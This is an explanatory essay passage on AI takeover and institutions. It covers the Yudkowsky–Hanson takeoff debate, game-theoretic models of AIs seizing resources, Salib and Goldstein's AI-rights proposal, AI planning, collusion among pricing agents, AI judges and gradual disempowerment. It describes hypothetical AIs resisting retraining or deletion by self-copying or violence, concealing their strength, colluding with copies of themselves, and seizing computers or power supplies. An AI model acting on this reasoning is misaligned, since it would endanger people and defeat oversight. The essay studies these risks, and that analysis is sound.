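If one AI became stronger than everyone else combined, no court could enforce a judgment against it. If several AIs stayed close in strength, a group of them could still punish one that broke the rules, though they might not have a reason to protect humans.

Most of the 2008 debate was about which of these would happen. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in which one AI would improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

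Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms uses each improvement to find the next. Suppose the first round improves it by 10 points, and each later round yields half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never add up to more than 20. If each round instead yields one and a half times as much, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and soon become enormous. He thought the returns were unlikely to fall in the narrow range where progress neither peters out nor grows explosively.

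A commenter called this a false dichotomy because growth that feeds on itself can happen at any rate. A savings account earning 3% interest feeds on itself, but takes more than 23 years to double. Hanson similarly argued that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, and that together they usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and tried to use its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, decades before most people used these technologies. But the team did not advance faster than the rest of the industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come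 from a large community.

Yudkowsky's example was the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees working together cannot do what one person can. He thought a better AI design might produce a similar jump, which adding more workers of the old kind could not match. Hanson replied that this would take a long run of powerful design insights, and he saw no sign of one in AI research. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, and he thought even that would be far from enough.

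The transformer, the design behind most large language models, gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. It was the kind of powerful design insight Yudkowsky expected, but Google researchers published it in 2017 and competitors soon built on it. Hanson had listed information leaks and shared standards among the things that keep rivals from falling far behind, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky worried more that one further discovery would let a single AI take over before rivals could benefit from sharing. He also suggested that the first AI to seize poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

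Hanson also objected that an AI's eventual superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice it growing. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that owners could miss the growth even without superintelligence, because developers do not know what a model can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards. This makes the owners' failure plausible, but it does not explain why only one developer would have such a model.

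### What could make seizure too risky

An AI that was unsure of winning might keep trading. Suppose a successful attack would gain it 100 units and trading would gain it 20. Attacking uses up 30 units whether or not it succeeds, and failure also ends the trade. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, it expects 100*p* − 30 from attacking, so it attacks only if *p* is above 50%. If it would also lose 60 units of its own property by failing, *p* has to be above about 69%. This protects people as long as the AI seriously doubts that it would win, and a much stronger AI may have little doubt.

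Rivals could further increase what the AI would lose from a seizure. Suppose the AI also trades with three other AIs, and each relationship is worth 20. If all three would stop dealing with it after a seizure, *C* rises from 30 to 90 and trade becomes the better choice again. But the three might prefer a share of the proceeds, unless they feared that the precedent would endanger their own property.

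There may also be fewer rival AIs than there appear to be. Yudkowsky and Soares count copies as a single AI if they all work towards the same end. A thousand agents at a thousand companies could be one AI in this sense, and would not keep one another in check. Separate AIs might also merge to avoid the losses that competing would bring.

Gradual progress would give people more time to deal with these problems. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they could test systems slightly below human level and involve governments before stronger ones arrived. The outcome would then depend on competition among many companies and states, with nobody really in control. But even if *C* falls gradually, seizure still follows if it drops below 80. People would have to use the extra time to keep *C* from falling below 80, or to build AIs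 that would not take the opportunity if it did.

### What would count as evidence

Comparative advantage is a matter of arithmetic, and an AI with no concern for people will, almost by definition, not spend resources to keep them alive unless it gets something in return. But how far one developer could pull ahead is an empirical question. The most useful measurement would be how long rivals take to match each new level of capability, and whether that delay grows as AIs do more of the research. Public rankings are only a rough guide, because a developer may have a stronger system it has not released.

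How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's, and two or three rivals together could plausibly restrain it. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable. Hanson himself guessed that an economy run by machine minds might double every week to month. Even a close race between developers in 2026 would therefore not show that they would stay close enough to police one another, because the lead would have to shrink as progress sped up.

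How much AIs would lose in a conflict with humans can also be partly measured. It depends on how long a data centre could operate without human staff and how much of the chip supply chain machines could run alone. As those figures rose, AIs would lose less by seizing resources, even if they stopped improving.

Researchers could also test whether copies of one model would act as separate parties. They could have one copy audit another that has a chance to steal from a human client. If the auditor reported theft by copies of itself less often than theft by a rival developer's model, a market full of those copies would have fewer independent enforcers than agents.

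## The proposal to give AIs property, contract and the right to sue

An AI deciding whether to trade with people or rob them also has to consider what people might do to it. The law currently lets a developer delete an AI that it finds pursuing the wrong goal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this threat makes violence more likely. They would give capable AIs the private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, which companies already have. The purpose is to keep humans safe, so the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

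### Why both sides would strike first

An AI system is its developer's property, and the developer has commercial reasons to replace a system that works partly toward its own goals. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. The owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. For the first system, retraining is almost as bad as deletion, because it would stop pursuing its current goal either way.

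The AI could resist, for instance by copying itself to outside servers, but police and courts would take the owner's side. An AI that killed one executive to avoid being shut down could expect reprisals from a much larger group. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if either side attacks, it will try to disempower the other permanently. They add that the developer benefits from shutting an AI down, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.

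Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff, and the second is the humans' payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
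| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is the AIs' dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises of peace do not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

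Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much either, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. In Becker's terms, the extra sanction *S* is close to zero.

Only the order of the payoffs matters. If a surprise attack had a payoff of only 2,500, perhaps because the victims could wreck what the attacker wanted, AIs that expected humans to leave them alone would do better to leave humans alone too. Peace would then be possible without any new rights, although each side would still attack if it expected an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

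The model also covers only AIs of moderate power. People can switch off a weak AI. In *44*, an interview with Salib for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pointed out that the dilemma disappears if one side knows it would win, and Salib agreed. An AI strong enough to win with few losses would prefer war to being left alone, so there would be no peaceful outcome that both sides wanted.

### How small trades could prevent a large war

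*AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on ordinary sales to discourage humans and AIs from attacking each other. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could spend on its own goal. If either party failed to deliver, a court could order it to pay. A contract not to attack each other would not work, since a successful attack would leave no court to hear the claim.

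Without a court, each sale is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. A party that takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, and both sides bear some legal costs, each ends up with 2. Keeping the bargain is then better whatever the other party does.

Each round of trade earns only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue, while an attack can succeed only once. Total earnings from trade pass 5,000 in round 1,667 (3 × 1,667 = 5,001). The published article gives this figure, though an online commenter put it at 1,661, which would bring in only 4,983.

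That figure assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. A footnote in the article suggests that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds, but with enough discounting no number of rounds is sufficient. If an AI values each round at 0.999 of the one before, endless trade is worth

3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000,

which is less than 5,000. For trade to be worth more than an attack, the AI must value the next round at more than 0.9994 of the present one.

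How patient the AI must be depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, the AI can value a gain a year away at about 80% of a gain today and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, it can discount the next year's gain by no more than 0.06%. Larger gains require less patience. If the gain is 300 a round instead of 3, the AI can discount the next round's gain by anything less than 6%. But the discount also has to include the chance that trade will end for some other reason, such as a new model taking the AI's customers.

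The model also makes peace look more likely than it should by assuming that a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. After 2,000 rounds, an AI would therefore have to give up 6,000 to get 5,000. A real attacker would probably keep much of its earlier income and compare the 5,000 only with what it could earn from future trade. Peace would therefore depend on future trade being worth enough at every point, even after round 1,667, when past earnings exceed 5,000.

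The article's appendix gives a shorter example in which each round of trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. Three rounds of trade bring in 12, so trading looks better than attacking. But an AI that could keep its earnings from the first two rounds and attack in the third would have 18. Humans would expect this and attack first, and the AI would expect that too, so neither side would cooperate even in the first round. The main text avoids this problem by assuming that nobody knows which round will be the last, since, according to a footnote, cooperation emerges only in a game of indefinite length.

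### How much trust peace would need

Even if future trade is valuable enough to sustain peace, each side still wants to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but neither wants to be the only one who turns up. Trading for ever and attacking immediately are both stable outcomes.

The amount of trust needed follows from their payoffs. Let *V* be the total value of peaceful trade to one side, and *p* the chance that the other side will also trade. Trading is worth *pV*. Attacking is worth 5,000 if the other side trades and 1,000 if it attacks, so trading is better only if

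*p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

A small advantage over war would not be enough to secure cooperation. If *V* is 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure the other will cooperate. At 6,000 it must be more than 50% sure, and at 14,000 more than 10%. On the article's undiscounted figures, *V* reaches 6,000 only after 2,000 rounds of trade. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade would be so large that cooperation would be the obvious choice.

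Granting AIs legal rights could also show them what humans intend. Salib and Goldstein want to grant these rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing. Giving up that profit would be a costly signal of peaceful intent, because people who planned to attack the AIs later would have less reason to give it up.

Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose, since most people never sue the shops they buy from. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that in a large economy it depends on law in the background. Current law would treat the coins in a future OpenAI model's cryptocurrency wallet as OpenAI's own, so the company could take everything the model had earned, even if the model had a perfect reputation.

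### Why not just forbid deletion

People worried about AI suffering usually propose something simpler, such as a right not to be deleted or forced to change goals. Salib and Goldstein call these wellbeing rights and model them as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs then get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. Neither side would gain by changing its move, so there is no war.

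But this peace is fragile. The transfer must be above 1,000, or the AIs will fight, and it must leave humans with more than 3,000, or humans will stop exploiting the AIs. Both conditions can be met only if exploitation was worth more than 4,000 to humans before the transfer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* shows that at 3,999 no transfer works. Oddly, if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would gain by attacking, because they would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

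Salib and Goldstein's other objection is that AIs would not believe the promise. Every improvement in an AI's treatment requires humans to give something up, so humans would always be tempted to take it back. Fearon, whom both they and Barnett cite, explained how such distrust can lead to war when power is shifting. The stronger side may attack now because it fears what the weaker side will do after gaining power. This is called a commitment problem because the weaker side cannot bind itself to use its future power with restraint.

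Extending one of the article's examples shows how this works. A war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to get 40% by fighting. They should be able to agree on a split that gives both more. But if the AIs' chance of winning will rise to 90% next year, war would then be worth 72% to them and 8% to humans, so the AIs could demand almost 92%. They might promise not to, but nothing would enforce the promise, so humans might prefer to fight now for an expected 40%.

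Private-law rights are meant to discourage war because humans and AIs would both gain from trade, and either side would lose future trade by attacking. But these rights don't stop power from shifting to the AIs. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, trade prevents a war only if it is worth more to them than what they could seize. Salib and Goldstein partly recognise this when they reject rights to self-improvement, unlimited copying and extensive privacy, which they fear AIs could use to gain power quickly or conceal their strength.

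### What trade between people shows

Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on human conflict. In a review of studies on trade and war, about twice as many linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

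These findings make it plausible that trade reduces conflict between groups that will keep living side by side. They are weaker evidence about trade with a partner that might stop needing the other side's workers. Britain and Germany also traded heavily before 1914 but still went to war, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War as a possible case of a state attacking because it feared a rising rival.

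### Whether free AIs would produce more

Salib and Goldstein also see an economic case for these rights. If AIs with these rights were more productive, humans would have a reason to grant the rights even without a danger of war. In two footnotes to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they suggest that bargaining with a weak AI might get more valuable work from it than forcing it would, and note that even a perfectly obedient AI could use prices to decide where its work would do the most good.

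An owner might use an AI to write advertisements worth $200 a day, not knowing that it could earn $1,000 a day designing drugs. If the AI could keep its earnings, it would have a reason to find the better job. But an owner who wanted more money could also hire the AI out to the highest bidder. The argument for letting AIs keep their earnings is strongest for an AI that has its own goals and holds back effort when it gets nothing in return. It is weaker for an AI that wants only to do as it is told, because that AI would gain nothing from a salary.

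Higher output would not necessarily make humans richer. If owned AIs produce 100 and humans keep all of it, and free AIs produce 150 but humans keep only 60%, they are left with 90 instead of 100. At that share, free AIs would have to produce at least 167 for humans to break even.

### If AIs no longer need human workers

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only as long as AIs gain something from people. At first AIs could buy land, machines or electricity from humans, but those sales would end once they owned what they wanted. In the long run, the peace would depend on human labour remaining worth buying. Comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. Salib and Goldstein also add a condition about which resource is scarce.

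Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible and which is short of computer chips. Controlling a repair robot would take up chips that it could use to find primes, so the AI might pay people to look after its servers instead. Keeping them alive would use few chips. If the AI were short of energy rather than chips, people's food and heating would use energy that its computers needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

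They suggest that a powerful AI might escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be scarce again. The opposite seems at least as likely, since an AI that can build factories can keep making chips until it runs short of electricity to run them.

Salib and Goldstein therefore also want to make sure AIs would still lose a lot by going to war. One of their suggestions is an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. This would hurt AIs more than people, who could go on using ordinary computers. The threat would deter AIs only while they still needed chip factories, but it would work even if no people had jobs.

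### What AIs might do with the money

An AI that can own property can save money, and could spend it on better hardware, weapons or political influence. A moderately powerful AI might keep the peace until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make an eventual war worse in this way. They still think rights reduce the danger overall, because in their model war is practically certain if AIs have no rights.

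The conclusion depends heavily on war being certain without AI rights. Suppose war is certain and humans have a 50% chance of surviving it. Suppose also that rights lead either to lasting peace or to a later war that humans are sure to lose. Rights then improve humans' chances if lasting peace is more than 50% likely. But if the chance of war without rights is only 30%, humans already have an 85% chance of surviving, so lasting peace would have to be more than 85% likely for rights to help. Salib and Goldstein think that if AIs are already too strong to resist, humans would die whether or not AIs had rights.

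*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes attaching duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons or political influence and on self-improvement without human oversight. Courts would also need a way to enforce these duties against AIs. An AI could pay human lobbyists, so the ban on buying political influence would have to cover the people and companies it hired. The paper takes no firm position on whether AIs should vote.

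### Whether people would leave the money alone

Humans would write the laws, at least at first, and could vote to confiscate what AIs had earned. Salib and Goldstein answer that confiscation would destroy the trade that made humans richer. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens own property in countries where they cannot vote, and that few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless.

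One of the proposal's own historical examples shows how confiscation can continue even when it harms the country. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. Lenders could not recover what imprisoned merchants owed them, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal. The Inquisition kept the proceeds while other people bore most of the losses, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. A model that treats humans as a single player leaves out this possibility. A government facing a deficit and an election might confiscate AI wealth even if its citizens would be poorer twenty years later.

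Salib and Goldstein also weaken the promise when they explain why they think granting rights too early would not be dangerous. If AIs tried and failed to take over, they say, people would probably unite to override the rights. This may reassure humans, but AIs would have less reason to rely on rights that could disappear after the first serious scare. A peaceful AI would have particular reason to worry if people were likely to punish all AIs for what one had done.

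### Who would pay to build an AI that owns itself

A developer that spends $1 billion training a model now keeps whatever the model earns. If the model owned its labour, the developer might earn money only by selling the model computing time, which competitors could sell too. Few investors would pay for training on those terms. Salib and Goldstein say companies are unlikely to give obsolete, less aligned systems their own bank accounts unless the law requires it.

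The law could let developers recover the $1 billion cost from the AI's income. If the model earned $200 million a year after expenses, an owner would recover the cost in five years, while a developer entitled to 30% of those earnings would need almost 17 years. A larger share would attract more investment but leave the AI with less to lose from a war. If the developer took 100%, the AI would gain no more from its work than it does as property.

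Losing ownership could also change how developers train their models. If the rights applied only to AIs that had goals of their own, developers would have a financial reason to prevent such goals from developing, or to hide them. A developer that found signs of independent goals could delete the model before anyone else tested it, so the AI would still be in danger, but at an earlier stage. Preventing this would require outside testing before the developer could act.

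Even with full rights, an older model whose customers had moved to a newer one would eventually stop running, because a right to make contracts does not oblige anyone to sell computing time to an AI that cannot pay. If the model foresaw this, it might have the same reason to attack as an AI facing deletion. Savings could help, since an AI that had invested its earnings could live on the returns, much as Hanson's retirees do. A developer's claim on the AI's income would therefore have to leave it enough to save.

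## The view that AI would displace markets and courts without a fight

AI could replace markets and courts even if it never broke a law or pursued goals of its own. If software planned production better than prices do, managers would use the software. If a program could tell both sides how a lawsuit would end, most would settle. A more pessimistic version of this view is that markets and courts would stay open but AI would cause them to stop serving most people.

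### What a planner would have to know

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information. An economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which steamer has room in its hold. Statistics leave this knowledge out because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

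That person also has to fit his plans to everyone else's, and prices let him do it without knowing much. He only has to see that the price has gone up, like the coffee drinkers who switch to tea after a frost. Hayek added that even a single mind holding all the data would have to give each resource a number reflecting its scarcity, or else rework the whole plan after every small change. So an AI planner could end buying and selling and still use something like prices in its own calculations, where nobody outside could see or dispute them.

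Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, had already asked why companies exist if prices coordinate people so well. A worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because the boss told him to, not because a price changed. Coase answered that using a market has costs, since buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A company saves some of these costs by hiring people who agree to take orders. It grows until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Managers make more mistakes as they take on more, so one giant company does not end up running everything.

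Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a company and the cost of using the market. The telephone made it cheaper to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier, so its effect on the size of companies depended on which cost fell more. The same is true of AI. Suppose a bakery hires outside delivery firms because finding and checking them costs $100 a week, while managing its own drivers would cost $120. If AI cuts the first cost to $50 and the second to $30, the bakery will switch to its own drivers, but if it cuts the first to $30 and the second to $50, the bakery will keep using outside firms.

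### The case for a bigger centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to favour central direction. It can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and help headquarters process far more data at once. For example, Walmart's analysts can now use till data to see which flavour of ice cream a neighbourhood likes, which only the shopkeeper used to know.

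Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. A manager who owns her ovens has a stronger reason to learn what her customers like, because she could still earn a living if she fell out with the chain. As long as that knowledge stays in her head, it is better in the model for her to own the ovens, as Hayek would have expected. Once software has recorded what she knows, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and it gains from running all the cafés to one plan.

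Let *N* be the number of cafés and *K* the number that headquarters has the capacity to coordinate. Let *λ* be how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth under joint direction, and *α* the share of its ordinary value that she could get on her own. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.5, a headquarters that can handle only ten of them needs a *λ* above about 15. If AI lets it handle all 100, a *λ* just above 1.5 is enough. The formula compares only total output, so the managers could lose even if the chain as a whole gained.

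Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite as evidence Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to schedule dough mixing and free samples at each shop. The four largest American retailers' market share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this rise came before modern AI, and other factors also helped large chains, so the figures show at most that information technology and market concentration have increased together.

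They are also figures about companies, which plan within a market. Walmart can compare its costs with a competitor's and buy from whichever manufacturer is cheapest. A planner of the whole economy would have no outside prices for comparison. Heng-fu Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as logistics, but argues that Hayek's argument still holds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list limits. People with unusual tastes are hard to predict, and a rover on Mars has to make some decisions alone because a signal takes at least four minutes to travel to Earth and back.

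In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replied that AI could instead move know-how from headquarters to local businesses. A franchise's manual already spells out much of what the local café does, while the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers, are often at headquarters. AI could give those skills to the café owner, who might then leave the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it.

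Goldfarb's argument depends on AI being widely available from several competing developers. Otherwise the café owner would depend on an AI developer instead of a company headquarters. Goldfarb cites Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite it for the opposite purpose. An economy of such companies would have many independent firms, with very few people making decisions in each.

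### Markets with cheaper haggling

By Coase's reasoning, AI could also shift activity from companies to markets. Peyman Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents could cheaply compare prices, negotiate and check that the other side has delivered. A family's agent could start bargaining over a summer rental eighteen months ahead and keep dozens of negotiations open, because its time costs almost nothing. It might also refuse phone contracts that make money from customers who misjudge how much they will use.

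AI would also make practical some market designs that economists have long admired. One is deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching two groups, such as job applicants and employers. Each applicant applies to her favourite employer, which provisionally keeps the best applicants it has seen and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Everyone has to rank a long list of options first, which few people have the patience for, but an AI agent that knew its user's tastes could do the ranking.

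Easier transactions also create problems. If job applications take no effort to write, employers receive thousands and struggle to find the right person. Sellers may make their prices more confusing to defeat the agents. A shopping site may also insist that customers use its own agent, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to rented bowling shoes. That agent could steer customers towards whatever suits the site. Shahidi and colleagues expect charges and identity checks to solve some of these problems, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners bill AI agents for visits. Their analysis explicitly leaves out superintelligence, so it describes markets in which people still decide what they want and send agents to get it.

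### How AI agents behave in test markets

Researchers have begun to test AI agents in artificial markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Gagan Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. A customer might want a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. Her agent isn't told which restaurants qualify or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents aren't told her budget. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose an order and pay. Because the customers and businesses are invented, the researchers can calculate the best possible result and compare it with what the agents achieved.

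The best models came close to it, but only when the search function worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, so a fast reply helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as a better product. This conflicts with Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that agents will send customers to the businesses that offer the best value. A marketplace could probably fix the bias toward first proposals by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all at once. Newer models might also not have this bias, since the experiment used models from 2025.

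Collusion between sellers' agents may be harder to stop. Say two shops buy an item for $6, sell it for $10 and split 100 customers a day, so each makes $200 a day. One could cut its price to $9, win all the customers and make $300. But if the other shop then matched any cut until both were selling at $6, the first would make $300 once and nothing afterwards. Both do better by leaving the price at $10, and each can work this out without communicating with the other.

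Simple learning programs can reach the same result by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which programs using Q-learning, a method that repeats actions that were rewarded before, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models in markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached high prices without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The August 2026 version of the paper identifies worry about price wars as one of the causes and reports similar results in auctions.

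Agents can also divide a market by product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put language models in charge of firms that chose how much of several goods to produce, and found that the models split the goods between them. This can raise profits. Suppose two firms can each make two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If both firms compete in both goods, each makes 4 units of each, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32. If each firm takes one good and makes 6 units of it, the price is 6, so each firm earns 36 and customers pay 50% more per unit.

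If real markets went this way, they would still look competitive. There would be many sellers and no secret meetings, and American law generally forbids competitors to agree on a price but allows each to set a high one independently. But a high price would no longer indicate scarcity, as Hayek said it did, and buyers would cut back on coffee even when it was plentiful. These were small simulated markets, and real ones have new entrants and large customers who bargain. A regulator could look for the same pattern in real markets by checking whether margins rise when competing sellers adopt pricing agents and fall again when a seller without one enters.

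### Law without judges

Lawmakers also have to decide how much to leave to the judgment of the people who must follow the law. A speed limit of 50 km/h is easy to follow, but too slow for an empty road at noon and too fast for an icy one at night. An instruction to drive reasonably suits every road, but a driver may learn what it required only when a judge rules on a crash. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that machines will make this choice unnecessary. Legislators would set a goal, and software would turn it into what Casey and Niblett call microdirectives, such as a dashboard display of the right speed for a particular driver on a particular road at that moment.

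Somebody would still have to choose the goal. If slowing the traffic on a road adds 1,000 hours a year to drivers' travel time and prevents one injury, and an hour is worth $20, the lower speed is justified only if avoiding the injury is worth more than $20,000. Voters can argue about that number if they can find it, but it would be easy to miss among the settings of a system that most drivers see only as a display.

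Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie take the idea furthest in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They think law could become complete enough that anyone could find out the legal result of a plan immediately and almost for free. People would still disagree about what had happened, but rarely about its legal consequences. Alarie co-founded Blue J, which sells tax research software, so he has both practical experience of legal prediction and a commercial interest in it.

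Better prediction should reduce the number of trials. Take a claim for $100,000, with a trial costing each side $10,000. If the claimant thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, she won't settle for less than $60,000. If the defendant thinks her chance is 40%, he won't pay more than $50,000, so they go to court. If both trust a program's estimate that her chance is 55%, she will accept anything above $45,000, he will pay up to $65,000, and they can settle.

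But AI also makes lawsuits cheaper, which has the opposite effect. Someone with an even chance of winning $2,000 will not pay a lawyer $1,500 to pursue it, but might well pay $50 for a program that drafts the claim. Courts could end up like the employers with thousands of job applications, busier than ever and less able to give each case proper attention. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained invented citations or other AI fabrications, and by late 2025 it had several hundred entries. The database is evidence that litigants are using AI carelessly, but it is a poor measure of how many extra cases there are, because it leaves out every filing in which the AI made no mistake or nobody noticed one.

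In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested a language model as a judge. They reused an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o responded more to precedent. The experiment cannot settle whether this made the model the better judge or showed that it lacked the mercy people want from one. GPT-4o was also much weaker than the models of 2026.

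The main objection to the legal singularity is that a good forecast of what judges will do is not a reason for them to do it. Suppose a county's courts have long given poor defendants longer sentences than rich ones for the same crime. An accurate program would predict another long sentence for a poor defendant, whose lawyer would want to argue that the practice was wrong. A program trained on American decisions up to the early 1950s would probably have predicted that segregated schools would survive *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that made them illegal. If people settled most disputes based on such predictions, courts would also issue fewer new rulings to train programs on, and the law would tend to stay as it was when the predictions began.

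People may also refuse to accept a machine's decision even if they think it is accurate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give criminal sentencing as an example of a decision that people may still want a human to make. AI is more likely to take over commercial disputes, because the parties can choose it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, with a human arbitrator reviewing its draft decisions. It would be useful to publish how often the human changes the drafts, although a reviewer might make no changes either because the drafts are excellent or because he or she has stopped reading them.

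### When institutions no longer need people

Markets and governments also treat people well because they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could gradually remove this need until people lost their influence over the institutions they depend on. Companies and governments would only have to keep responding to their current incentives for this to happen, even if no AI turned hostile and no single system suddenly overtook the others.

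In the economy, the process starts when an employer replaces staff with AI because it does the work for less. Competitors have to do the same or charge more. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to owners. AI doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 20 and owners get 180, so people who live on wages can buy only a third of what they used to. Businesses produce for those who can pay, so builders put up fewer cheap flats and more data centres. Prices still signal scarcity, as Hayek described, but what counts as scarce depends on what people with money want, and most people now have less money.

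*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this path to its final stage, in which people without work cannot afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Governments depend on people in more ways than companies do. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, much of it from wages. Governments also need officials to carry out laws and soldiers or police to enforce them, and any of these people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, the troops they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. A government that taxed data centres and ran its offices and police with AI would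 have less reason to worry about strikes or refused orders. It could go on holding elections and hearing lawsuits, but most people would have become, in the terms of Hume and Hart, too weak to make anyone feel their resentment.

Changes in the economy and the state could reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that companies in concentrated markets have more money for lobbying, and that companies whose AI systems answer people's questions also influence what voters know. They add that people may invest less in their education if skills stop paying, which could weaken democracy in the longer term.

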